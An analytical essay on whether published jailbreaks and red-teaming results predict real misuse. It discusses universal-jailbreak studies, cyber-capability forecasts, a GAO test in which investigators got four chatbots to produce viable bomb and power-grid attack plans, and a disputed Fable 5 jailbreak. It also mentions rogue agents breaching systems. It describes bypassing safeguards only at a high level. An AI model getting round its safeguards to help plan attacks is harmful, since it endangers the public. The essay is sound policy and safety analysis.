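In 2024, developers had trouble preventing misuse on even a single topic. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop models from helping people make bombs. An answer counted as a failure only if human judges agreed that it went well beyond Wikipedia and gave a middle-school pupil enough detail to build a lethal device.

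The researchers tested ordinary refusal training, extra training against known jailbreaks, and separate filters. A set of 321 existing bomb jailbreaks failed against every leading model except versions of GPT-3.5. But a short request that the researchers wrote by hand, about one unusual type of bomb, worked on every leading model in at least 20% of tries. They then built their own filter, which stopped all but one of the 321 jailbreaks, but that one got through consistently. Every defence they tested failed against at least one attack. (The attackers could see the filters' instructions, which outsiders usually can't.)

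If no defence is reliable even for one topic, a failure on bombs is a reasonable sign of trouble elsewhere. Since then, however, developers have invested heavily in protecting a few topics, above all biological weapons. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the time that the British institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests:

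| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different requests | Other misuse: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours |
| Same kind of request, different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |
| Biological misuse, models released six months apart | Earlier model: 10 minutes | Later model: more than 7 hours |

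Jailbreaking the model in the first row took 30 times as long for biological requests as for other requests. A tester who jailbroke it on other topics in ten minutes would have learned very little about its protection against biological misuse. Xander Davies of the institute attributes the gap to targeted investment by developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) calls expert time a rough measure, and the table covers only a few models, but one tester working slowly is unlikely to explain differences this large.

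The institute also found that more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. This supports the defenders of red-teaming in one respect, because it suggests that a weakness won't go away just because the next model is more capable. Fixing it takes deliberate effort, which developers have mostly put into the topics that worry them most.

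*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares explosives and biology directly, using tests from July 2026. It tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on models from four developers, covering five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. An expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI had apparently fixed the weakness in biology but not the one in explosives.

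The count of zero may be too low, because a human check found that the automated grader had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. But the same grader had found ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so the improvement is probably real.

Some attacks carry over from one subject to another. On Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, many of the expert's combinations worked in three or more of the five subjects, while combinations chosen at random tended to work in only one. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of the 1,500 combinations was universal in any subject. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. The AI Security Institute had announced an automated attack of that kind in February 2026 that works against the best-defended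 systems. That spring, its researchers spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests on GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Attackers can get past the safeguards on the best-protected topics too, but usually with a different attack that takes more resources. The formula for added harm therefore needs a separate estimate of q, the chance of getting past the safeguards, for each kind of misuse.

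A successful jailbreak on bomb requests can be weak evidence that a model's biological safeguards are also weak. Suppose half of all models have weak biological safeguards, and testers can jailbreak bomb requests on all of those models and on 90% of the rest. A successful bomb jailbreak then raises the probability that a model's biological safeguards are weak from 50% to only 53%. The reverse inference is safer. Timm and colleagues argue that if a tester easily breaks the protection a developer has put the most resources into, the developer's other protections are probably no better.

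### The record in cyberattacks

Cybersecurity is the best place to check whether harmless failures become dangerous as models improve, because researchers there made dated forecasts and developers later published real cases. In May 2025, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, predicted how models would change crime committed for money. Their starting point is a simple equation:

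Value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

Finding a flaw is expensive, so criminals have mostly attacked software with millions of users and treated every victim alike. Suppose a flaw in a program with 1,000 users would earn an attacker $2 per user. The attacker would lose $3,000 by paying an expert $5,000 to find it, but would gain $1,900 if a model found it for $100. If the program had a million users, the expert's fee would hardly matter. Cheap expertise therefore makes small targets worth attacking and lets criminals tailor an attack to each victim.

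Carlini and colleagues tested both ideas. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 Enron employees, and it correctly identified one who was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars. They also had a newer Claude model examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them severe. The run cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, excluding the human checking. The researchers thought both attacks were still too expensive to use widely but expected prices to fall.

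The forecast of tailored extortion came true quickly. Later in 2025 Anthropic reported the criminal who had used Claude Code to read victims' financial records and set each ransom accordingly. The match is imperfect, because a person directed that operation and its targets were organisations, while Carlini and colleagues had described automated blackmail of individuals. Anthropic, which reported the case, also employed Carlini.

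Their statements about what models couldn't do went out of date almost as fast. In May 2025 they wrote that current models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software and were unlikely to help state attackers much. By October 2026 the computer scientist Stephen Casper, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), was describing models at the level of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as superhuman at finding vulnerabilities and at persistent cyberattacks.

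The AI Security Institute also underestimated the pace. It measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, in hours of expert work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

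In December 2025, models still mostly failed the second and third of nine stages in one of the institute's simulated attacks. A year later, the institute tried out a hardened company network that had taken five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. A typical attempt cost $168.

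That test had no human defenders and the model's safeguards were off, so it is evidence about capability and not about q. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended, and that nobody measured how much they would help a human attacker. But attacks outside the laboratory have increased. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but doesn't describe what the AI contributed.

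For cyberattacks, the defenders were right that weak safeguards would matter more once models could act. The jailbreaks of 2023 may not have helped anyone foresee the details, though. Zou and colleagues' attacks worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, but the best-documented extortion case two years later involved a Claude model. The developers had replaced both models by then, so the case isn't a fair test of the old success rates, but it does show that those rates were of little use for predicting which future product a criminal would find most useful.

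### Predictions that have not come true

Kolter's main example of a dangerous system was one that a stranger could hijack through prompt injection. Three years later, few losses from such hijacking are on record. In most recorded attacks involving AI agents, the user was the attacker. Harvard Gazette also reports that in 2026 rogue agents from four developers breached hundreds of corporate and government systems, which is a separate danger. Kolter was right to expect trouble from agents, but so far most of it has not come from prompt injection.

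The published cases include no equally clear example of the attacks on little-used software that Carlini and colleagues forecast. Such attacks might be happening unnoticed, since a program with 800 users may have nobody watching for them. When the researchers reported the flaws they had found in browser extensions, only one developer replied.

Predictions about terrorism have a longer history of failure. After the attacks of September 2001, US officials were preoccupied with the fear that terrorists would acquire weapons of mass destruction, which helped lead to the invasion of Iraq. In the two decades after the invasion, terrorists produced only relatively crude weapons of this kind, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. The article nevertheless argues that AI and synthetic biology may now make the old fear realistic. One reason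 it gives is that AI industry leaders, rather than politicians, are raising the alarm this time. That is weak evidence, because industry leaders also have their own interests.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, similarly found that many of the anticipated uses remained hypothetical. It argued that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That preference is a good reason to doubt predictions of exotic weapons, but chatbots are also cheap, accessible and easy to adapt. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reported on interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, who described using AI to operate captured weapons, study failed attacks and learn how to arm drones. According to the article, none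 of this has yet led to the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about.

The researchers who ran the 2023 hackathon and classroom exercise warned that language models would spread the ability to cause a pandemic. Trials have since found that the models help people a lot with computer-based tasks, but have found no clear benefit in the laboratory. Casper says there has been no major biological or chemical incident so far. The warnings gave no deadline, so nobody can yet say they were wrong.

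### The precedent of image classifiers

Research on image classifiers shows that a weakness can be real and lasting without attackers making much use of it. By 2013, researchers had found that they could alter a picture so slightly that people saw no difference but a classifier gave it the wrong label. Many later studies limited the attacker to changing each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3%. This limit made it easy to define attacks and compare defences.

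Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even this "toy" problem remained largely unsolved after a decade of work. Kolter, who had worked on it for years, told his audience that the field had made little or no progress. The available defences reduced classifiers' accuracy so much that nobody was willing to use them.

Meanwhile, criminals who wanted to fool machine-learning systems mostly used simpler methods than the ones researchers studied, as Apruzzese and colleagues found in their 2022 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Researchers' attacks typically depended on calculating a gradient, which an attacker can use to find the small changes to the input that would most increase the chance of an error.

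The automated jailbreak that Kolter demonstrated also relies on gradients, which his team calculated on open-weight models before copying the resulting text into ChatGPT. Attackers in the developers' threat reports mostly use false pretexts, as the precedent would suggest. But the precedent is much less reassuring about plain-language jailbreaks, because anyone can write one. Attackers also have more to gain, since a coding agent that breaks into a company on request can make them money, which a mislabelled photograph rarely does.

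Kolter also expected companies to decide on economic grounds whether to defend chatbots against such attacks, and thought that doing so was probably not worthwhile. As evidence, he described a period in 2023 when ChatGPT would begin a forbidden answer and then retract it. He guessed that OpenAI had added a filter, then removed it because it hindered ordinary users. His judgement no longer holds for biological weapons, where developers now use filters despite their drawbacks, but it still seems to hold for many other topics.

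Rando and colleagues think progress will be even harder with language models. An attack on an image classifier has to stay close to the original image, but an attacker can send a chatbot any text. Automated searches work poorly on text, so human experts still find the strongest attacks. Developers also change their closed models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat. The researchers warn that another decade of work may bring little progress.

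### Which attacks are worth studying

Javier Rando, that paper's lead author, has also asked his colleagues to stop writing most jailbreak papers. In a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, he compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which research teams competed for years for higher scores. Researchers take a model known to be vulnerable, vary a known trick, and report a success rate five percentage points higher. If a developer has blocked one fictional scenario, finding another that works adds almost nothing, because everyone already knew the block hadn't fixed the underlying weakness.

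Rando wants new papers to break a defence that someone has claimed is robust, or to examine a new kind of system, such as agents. He reports that some colleagues object that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, and that even incremental papers train people who may later do something better. Some also see progress in the growing robustness of commercial systems, but Rando thinks most of that progress comes from closed products with many components, whose workings outsiders can't study.

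ICML's *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, similarly criticises researchers' threat models. It says that research using advanced optimisation to find the worst possible input has some value, but has crowded out other work without anyone checking whether the jailbreaks it finds matter for safety. Researchers have mostly ignored attackers who wear a model down over a long conversation, even though such attackers are very common. Success rates have also become misleading because developers now want their models to refuse less often and with less moralising, so an old benchmark may count an answer as a successful attack even though the developer's current policy allows it.

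Rando and colleagues accept that researchers may study attacks either to expose real vulnerabilities or to gain scientific understanding. Zou and colleagues' paper arguably did both when it appeared in 2023. It showed that text tuned on open-weight models could jailbreak commercial ones, and nobody could explain why. Kolter's best guess was that the models had learned the same odd patterns from similar training data. Such work can be worthwhile even if no criminal ever uses the attack. But researchers who justify an attack as science can't also cite it as evidence of a coming threat unless they explain who would use it and why a simpler attack wouldn't work.

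### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

A warning counts as a prediction only if it specifies an outcome that would show it was wrong. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026). In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and try to work out what led to it. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur.

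In his Harvard Gazette interview, Casper defined a major event as terrorism that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Based on reported casualties, the 2025 Delhi car bombing would fall short of this threshold, and it was a conventional bombing. The definition does not specify how much the AI must have contributed. An attack could kill 60 people after its planners had asked a chatbot one trivial question, so forecasters need to agree beforehand whether any use of AI counts or only use that helped the attackers.

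Casper expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. Developers of closed models can combine refusal training, filters and user monitoring, which he thinks gives strong protection when done well. But he says that anyone can find about 15,000 models online whose refusals users have already removed. Removing refusals from a new model costs at most a few thousand dollars.

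This forecast could be wrong, since terrorists might jailbreak one of the best-defended models. But after a successful attack, people might be tempted to call any model's safeguards poor. Forecasters could prevent this by choosing a measure in advance, such as whether Timm and colleagues had found a universal jailbreak for the model before the attack. If Casper is right, the first major attackers would more likely use a model that needs no jailbreak, or only an easy one, so a jailbreak that takes experts many hours on a well-defended model is a poor guide to how that attack will happen.

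The forecast doesn't include a date for the attack. Casper said only that there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He was more specific about capability. Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, he thought one might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. The AI Security Institute had already found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If Casper's date proves right, it will confirm his forecast of what models can do, but harm also depends on who uses them and how well their targets are defended.

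It also takes a long time to tell good forecasters of rare disasters from bad ones. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a major attack within two years at 50% and another puts it at 5%. If the attack happens, the evidence favours the first analyst by 10 to 1 (0.50 / 0.05). If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.9 to 1 (0.95 / 0.50), and the first can reasonably say that the danger was real.

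Red-teamers could learn faster by forecasting common events. Anyone who publishes a jailbreak as a warning could predict how many of the accounts a developer bans for real misuse over the next year will have used it, and the developer could then check its logs. If it usually found none, published jailbreaks would have as poor a record of predicting threats as the tiny changes to photographs.

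## Two government tests in 2026

US officials acted on two red-teaming results in 2026. In June the government restricted access to Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of a reported jailbreak, and customers could not use either model for 19 days. In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, published the results of a test in which four popular chatbots helped its investigators plan attacks, and a senator promised hearings.

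Results like these may support any of four claims: that a safeguard failed, that the output is accurate, that the output helps someone who didn't already have the information, and that someone will be harmed. GAO has good evidence for the first two. In the June case, even whether a safeguard failed is in dispute.

### How GAO tested the chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercially available AI. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes two scenarios that the agency chose after talking to experts: a home-made bomb intended to kill or injure many people, and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy. GAO took the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It labelled them A to D and did not disclose which was which.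 According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the versions were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

The investigators posed as ordinary users, without the developers' knowledge. They obtained a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours, though GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Both chatbots in the bombing scenario suggested a vehicle bomb, a specific building in a major city, and an exact date and time. Both chatbots in the grid scenario named specific substations, but only one suggested when to attack. One proposed using a drone, and the other proposed firearms.

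All four chatbots' safeguards responded at some point by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. GAO got past them with common techniques and withheld its prompts from the public. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safety measures or errors.

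Suspending an account after the user has the plan doesn't keep the plan from them. It could still help prevent an attack if the developer also told the police, since an attacker needs time to gather materials. The question of whether a developer should tell the police also arose after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

The test clearly supports the claim that safeguards failed, but it was too small to estimate reliably how often they would fail. If the true chance of getting a plan were only 47%, four successes in four tests would still happen about 5% of the time, and GAO ran only one trial per chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance, that the tests captured one point in time, and that they did not support comparisons between chatbots.

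More trials of the same kind would not have let anyone rank the chatbots, because each faced only one scenario. If the two in the bombing scenario had resisted longer, nobody could tell whether they had better safeguards or had received a request that developers guard against more carefully. With only these scenarios tested, the result is also limited evidence about other subjects, especially biological weapons, which developers guard against most carefully.

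### Three bad answers in 325

OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The attack success rate would be 0.9% if counted by response but 100% if counted by plan, because the investigators set out to get one plan from ChatGPT and got it.

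Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described a similar discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts. Its representatives said that a third of the answers were benign, a third were refusals, and a third redirected the user towards something less harmful. Walsh called this "almost showing off their safeguards". He thought the safeguards had failed, because the investigators got what they wanted.

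Walsh is right to count by plan when an attacker can keep asking. If each request independently had a 3 in 325 chance of drawing a bad answer, someone who sent 325 requests would have a 95% chance of getting at least one bad answer. A very low failure rate per answer therefore gives little protection against such a user, and a developer has to notice the pattern across the conversation to stop them.

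OpenAI's count also raises a question about where the plan came from. If only three answers broke its rules, then either ChatGPT supplied most of its help in answers that OpenAI considers acceptable, or the investigators supplied much of the plan themselves. The first possibility is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, because most questions that come up in planning an attack are innocuous on their own. Blocking the three bad answers would then leave most of the help in place, though it might remove the part that mattered most. (OpenAI was grading its own product, and GAO might have counted more than three.)

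OpenAI's main complaint concerned the second possibility. The company argued that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk confirms that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses while also drawing on outside sources and their own experience. In reply, GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

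That reply shows that ChatGPT contributed, but not how much. In the 2024 RAND trial, a team skilled at jailbreaking wrote the best plan but got little of it from the model. GAO's investigators may likewise have been better at finding and combining information than the people GAO is worried about.

### Whether the plans would have worked

Most red-teamers stop once a grader has marked an answer as harmful. GAO also checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Its investigators showed one chatbot's instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate, Walsh said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Other experts confirmed that the attacks on the grid would have an effect. GAO concluded that the plans were "largely viable".

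The investigators also found mistakes. One chatbot proposed attacking an event on a date when it was not taking place. Maps for the grid attacks were inaccurate. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that one map put roads in the wrong place and that, in another case, a site's high walls would have made the targets hard to see.

Walsh told Cybernews that the two chatbots in the bombing scenario were "free of hallucinations" and that only the grid plans had problems. But only those two chatbots gave exact dates, so the mistaken date presumably came from one of them. Walsh may have been referring only to the instructions for the device.

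These errors probably wouldn't have stopped a careful attacker. Anyone can check the date of a public event, and a person who visits a substation will see the wall. A mistake in the instructions for an explosive would be much harder for a novice to find, and the expert found none in the instructions he saw. The errors still add some risk for the attacker, because someone might notice each visit to check a site.

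GAO stresses that it assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. It modified some checks for safety and left some instructions untested. The commander's judgement is therefore evidence about the device's design, assuming somebody builds it correctly. In the eight-week laboratory trial, novices with plenty of written advice mostly failed at the practical work. Bomb-making may be easier than virology, but nobody in GAO's test had to build anything.

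Despite these limits, the expert checks make the test stronger evidence than an ordinary jailbreak transcript. GAO's critics can't easily dismiss the plans as the kind of empty text that Souly and colleagues found behind one published success rate.

### Anthropic's objection

In its letter to GAO, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes that any one of them can be defeated. It also said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes Anthropic's request for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results".

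Its main objection was that GAO had no baseline. GAO did not know what the investigators could have planned using ordinary internet searches, so it could not measure uplift. GAO agreed that a test with a control group would have value, but said it had not set out to measure whether AI made planning faster.

That answer is adequate for GAO's claim that chatbots can produce such plans, but not for its claim about speed. GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet, but that AI had taken hours to complete plans that "could have taken weeks or months". It measured how long the work took with AI but only estimated how long it would have taken without it. Finishing in 12 hours is nearly seven times as fast if a planner without AI needs two 40-hour weeks, but only twice as fast if that planner could do the work in 24 hours with a search engine.

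The estimate is plausible, because assembling a plan from scattered sources takes time and chatbots are good at summarising. But earlier evidence is mixed. GPT-4 saved no time in OpenAI's 2024 trial, although it was a much weaker model and the tasks were about biology. Saving two weeks might matter most to an angry person who would otherwise lose interest within days.

GAO also wrote that chatbots could suggest ideas or methods that basic research wouldn't readily turn up. Such suggestions are a stronger reason for concern than speed, and they alarmed the microbiologist David Relman in his own test. Their effect on risk is hard to judge without a comparison, because a planner working without AI might have come up with equally good ideas, or might have settled for a worse plan that was still dangerous.

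Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the test look inconclusive, but its objection is sound, and GAO conceded most of it. Because the test had no baseline, the risk added by the chatbots is unknown, so the objection is not evidence that they added none.

### What the other companies said

The developers most often replied that their newer models are safer. Google said GAO had tested earlier models and that it keeps improving its safeguards. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson making the same point and citing improvements in the GPT-6 family. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests, including the model's ability to recognise hidden criminal intent.

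A developer can say this about almost any published red-teaming result, because writing and reviewing a report takes months. GAO tested the chatbots in the spring and released its findings on 18 November, by which time all four companies had changed their products. The reply may well be true, but a developer who gives it concedes that the safeguards failed while people were using the tested models. Outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards would still fail unless somebody repeats the test.

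OpenAI replayed the requests behind the 325 responses using GPT-6 Astra. The model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and it refused the requests that had led to the three bad answers. The replay is a useful check that OpenAI has fixed a known failure, but it is weak evidence that GAO's investigators would now fail to get bad answers, because it sends the old requests in a fixed order. A live investigator would change the next request after a refusal, as the investigators did in the spring.

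SpaceXAI also said that it moderates some accounts more strictly than others. GAO used paid accounts in the United States, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones, so a test with free accounts might have met more resistance. But an attacker in the United States could also pay for an account, so GAO's choice seems realistic for the domestic attacks it simulated. Paying usually leaves a record that could help the police afterwards.

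### Hassan's reading

Hassan will chair the Senate committee on homeland security when the new Congress begins in January. She said that a terrorist could log on to an AI platform and in under 12 hours have a "concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. She called the threat "no longer theoretical" and said a major AI-assisted attack was a question of "when — not if" unless Congress acted.

Her first statement is close to what GAO found, but it leaves out what the investigators contributed. Her prediction is about harm, and the test provides no evidence on how many people want to carry out such an attack or how many of them would use a chatbot. GAO concluded only that the plans could have done grave harm if the investigators had been malicious and had carried them out.

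Hassan's prediction may still be right. The bombings in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Delhi show that some attackers consult chatbots, and GAO's test shows that a chatbot can give them a plan that experts consider viable. Neither shows that an attacker succeeded because of a chatbot. Hassan gave no date and did not say how much the AI would have to contribute, so her prediction would be difficult to disprove.

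GAO made no recommendations because it had reviewed private products rather than a government programme. Hassan wants stronger safeguards before models are released, regular updates afterwards, and reports to law enforcement about illegal activity. She is also considering a requirement for more rigorous safety testing. GAO's results support better testing before release, because GAO got past the safeguards of chatbots that were already on sale. They also support faster monitoring, because the suspension came too late.

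The other obstacles an attacker faces determine whether improving chatbots is the best use of effort. Homeland Security Newswire describes the chatbots' safeguards as a weak first lock and argues that how much their failure matters depends on the defences behind them, most of which it considers unfinished. Walsh similarly told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the shop for an attacker.

The formula for added harm gives the same answer. Suppose tighter controls on chemicals stopped half of all would-be bombers, whether or not they had used a chatbot. The chances of success with the chatbot (s1) and without it (s0) would both halve. The difference between them would also halve, and so would the harm the chatbot adds, even if everyone could still get past its safeguards.

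### The Fable 5 jailbreak

The June dispute concerned a much smaller demonstration. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both for everyone until 1 July.

Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the government's report at Anthropic's request, considered the demonstration ordinary defensive work. She thought no safeguard had failed, because the model is supposed to repair faulty code.

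Anthropic's own defence was about marginal risk and could hold even if Moussouris was wrong. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. If so, an attacker who got past the safeguards would have gained nothing new.

It is hard to settle whether the output was misuse because a list of flaws can help both a programmer who wants to repair them and a criminal who wants to exploit them. Scale AI's method scores the request separately from the answer. Under that method, a plain request to repair one's own code would count as legitimate, and refusing it would be an error. The same request about someone else's system would look quite different, so whether the output was misuse depends partly on whose code it was.

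Anthropic's remark that the flaws were already known offers limited reassurance. Testers often use known flaws because they can check the answers, and a model that finds them without looking them up may be able to find new ones too. The request would then be a proxy attack, with the known flaws standing in for worse ones. Anthropic's more important point is that public models could find the same flaws. If that is correct, the demonstration did not reveal an ability unique to Fable 5.

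The government might have had good reasons that it chose not to publish. The computer scientist Stephen Casper has described models at the level of Mythos 5 as superhuman at finding vulnerabilities. An official who believed that a bypass for minor flaws would also work for severe ones could reasonably prefer to suspend access first and investigate afterwards, since a suspension, unlike a theft, can be reversed. Anthropic itself adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on the basis of a small and uncertain trial.

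But the order doesn't fit that reasoning well. Excluding foreign nationals doesn't repair a broken safeguard, because every American user can still use the same technique. The order makes more sense if the government was mainly worried about foreign access to a powerful model, in which case the jailbreak was only part of the argument. The models' return on 1 July doesn't settle who was right, because the government could have lifted its restrictions if it no longer believed the jailbreak was serious or if it was satisfied with new safeguards.

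### Evidence and consequences

| Claim | GAO's test | The report on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard failed | Yes, on all four chatbots | Moussouris says no |
| The output was accurate | Largely, according to experts | Anthropic says the flaws were real but minor |
| It helped someone who lacked the information | Not measured, though GAO thinks it saved time | Anthropic says no |
| Someone will be harmed | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

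The better-documented result has so far had milder consequences. GAO explained how it chose the chatbots, had experts check their output, printed the companies' objections and accepted several of them. Its findings led to a promise of hearings. In June, by contrast, the government gave no details, and customers lost two products for nearly three weeks. Those customers presumably included programmers who used the models to repair code, so the restriction may have weakened some of the defences it was meant to protect.

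Governments sometimes have to act before they have good evidence, and this one may have had secret intelligence about Fable 5. But outsiders can't assess a decision without knowing which of the four claims it depends on. If the government had alleged a failed safeguard in its order, Moussouris's reply would have been relevant, and if it had alleged a new ability, Anthropic's would have been.

Anthropic has a stake in both disputes and made much the same argument each time, that people could get the information elsewhere. In November it was one of four companies whose products had failed, and GAO agreed that a comparison was missing. In June its two best models were off the market, and it had chosen Moussouris, the outside expert who defended it. She has her own reputation to protect, and her account is specific enough to be useful, but it would be more convincing if the government had also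 asked an independent expert to read the report. Anyone with the same code could test Anthropic's claim about other public models without having to trust the company.

### One more measurement for each

GAO needed a control group. It could have given the same two scenarios to teams of similar investigators, let half of them use AI and the other half only the internet with AI summaries blocked, and had the same experts judge every plan without knowing which teams had used AI. The experts in the actual test saw no plans written without AI, so nobody knows how they would have rated such plans.

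If the time saving is as large as GAO believes, comparing teams with and without AI would not have taken many people. Suppose that teams without AI need 80 hours on average, teams with it need 12, and individual teams typically differ from their group's average by a factor of two. A test with four teams in each group would then have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A finding that both groups took two days would have supported Anthropic, while a sevenfold difference would have given GAO's estimate experimental support.

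For Fable 5, the government could have run one set of faulty programs through the model in two ways, with a plain request and with the reported technique, and then through the best rival models that were publicly available. The set should include flaws that nobody had published, so that a model couldn't rely on having read about them. With 20 flaws, the three readings of the dispute predict different results. The numbers here are invented:

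| If this reading is right | Fable 5, plain request | Fable 5, reported technique | Best other public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard failed (Moussouris) | 15 | 15 | Any number |
| A safeguard failed but added nothing (Anthropic) | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| The jailbreak released a new ability | 5 | 15 | 5 |

In the first row, the technique makes no difference because the model would have done the work anyway. If the rival models found only 5 flaws, the government might still worry about Fable 5, but the concern would be what the model does in normal use, and fixing the jailbreak wouldn't help. In the second row, withdrawing Fable 5 alone would achieve little, since an attacker could switch to a rival. That result could still justify rules for all such models, because a comparison with rivals hides the risk they create together. The jailbreak itself gives an attacker something new only in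 the third row, and that would be a good reason to restrict this model in particular.
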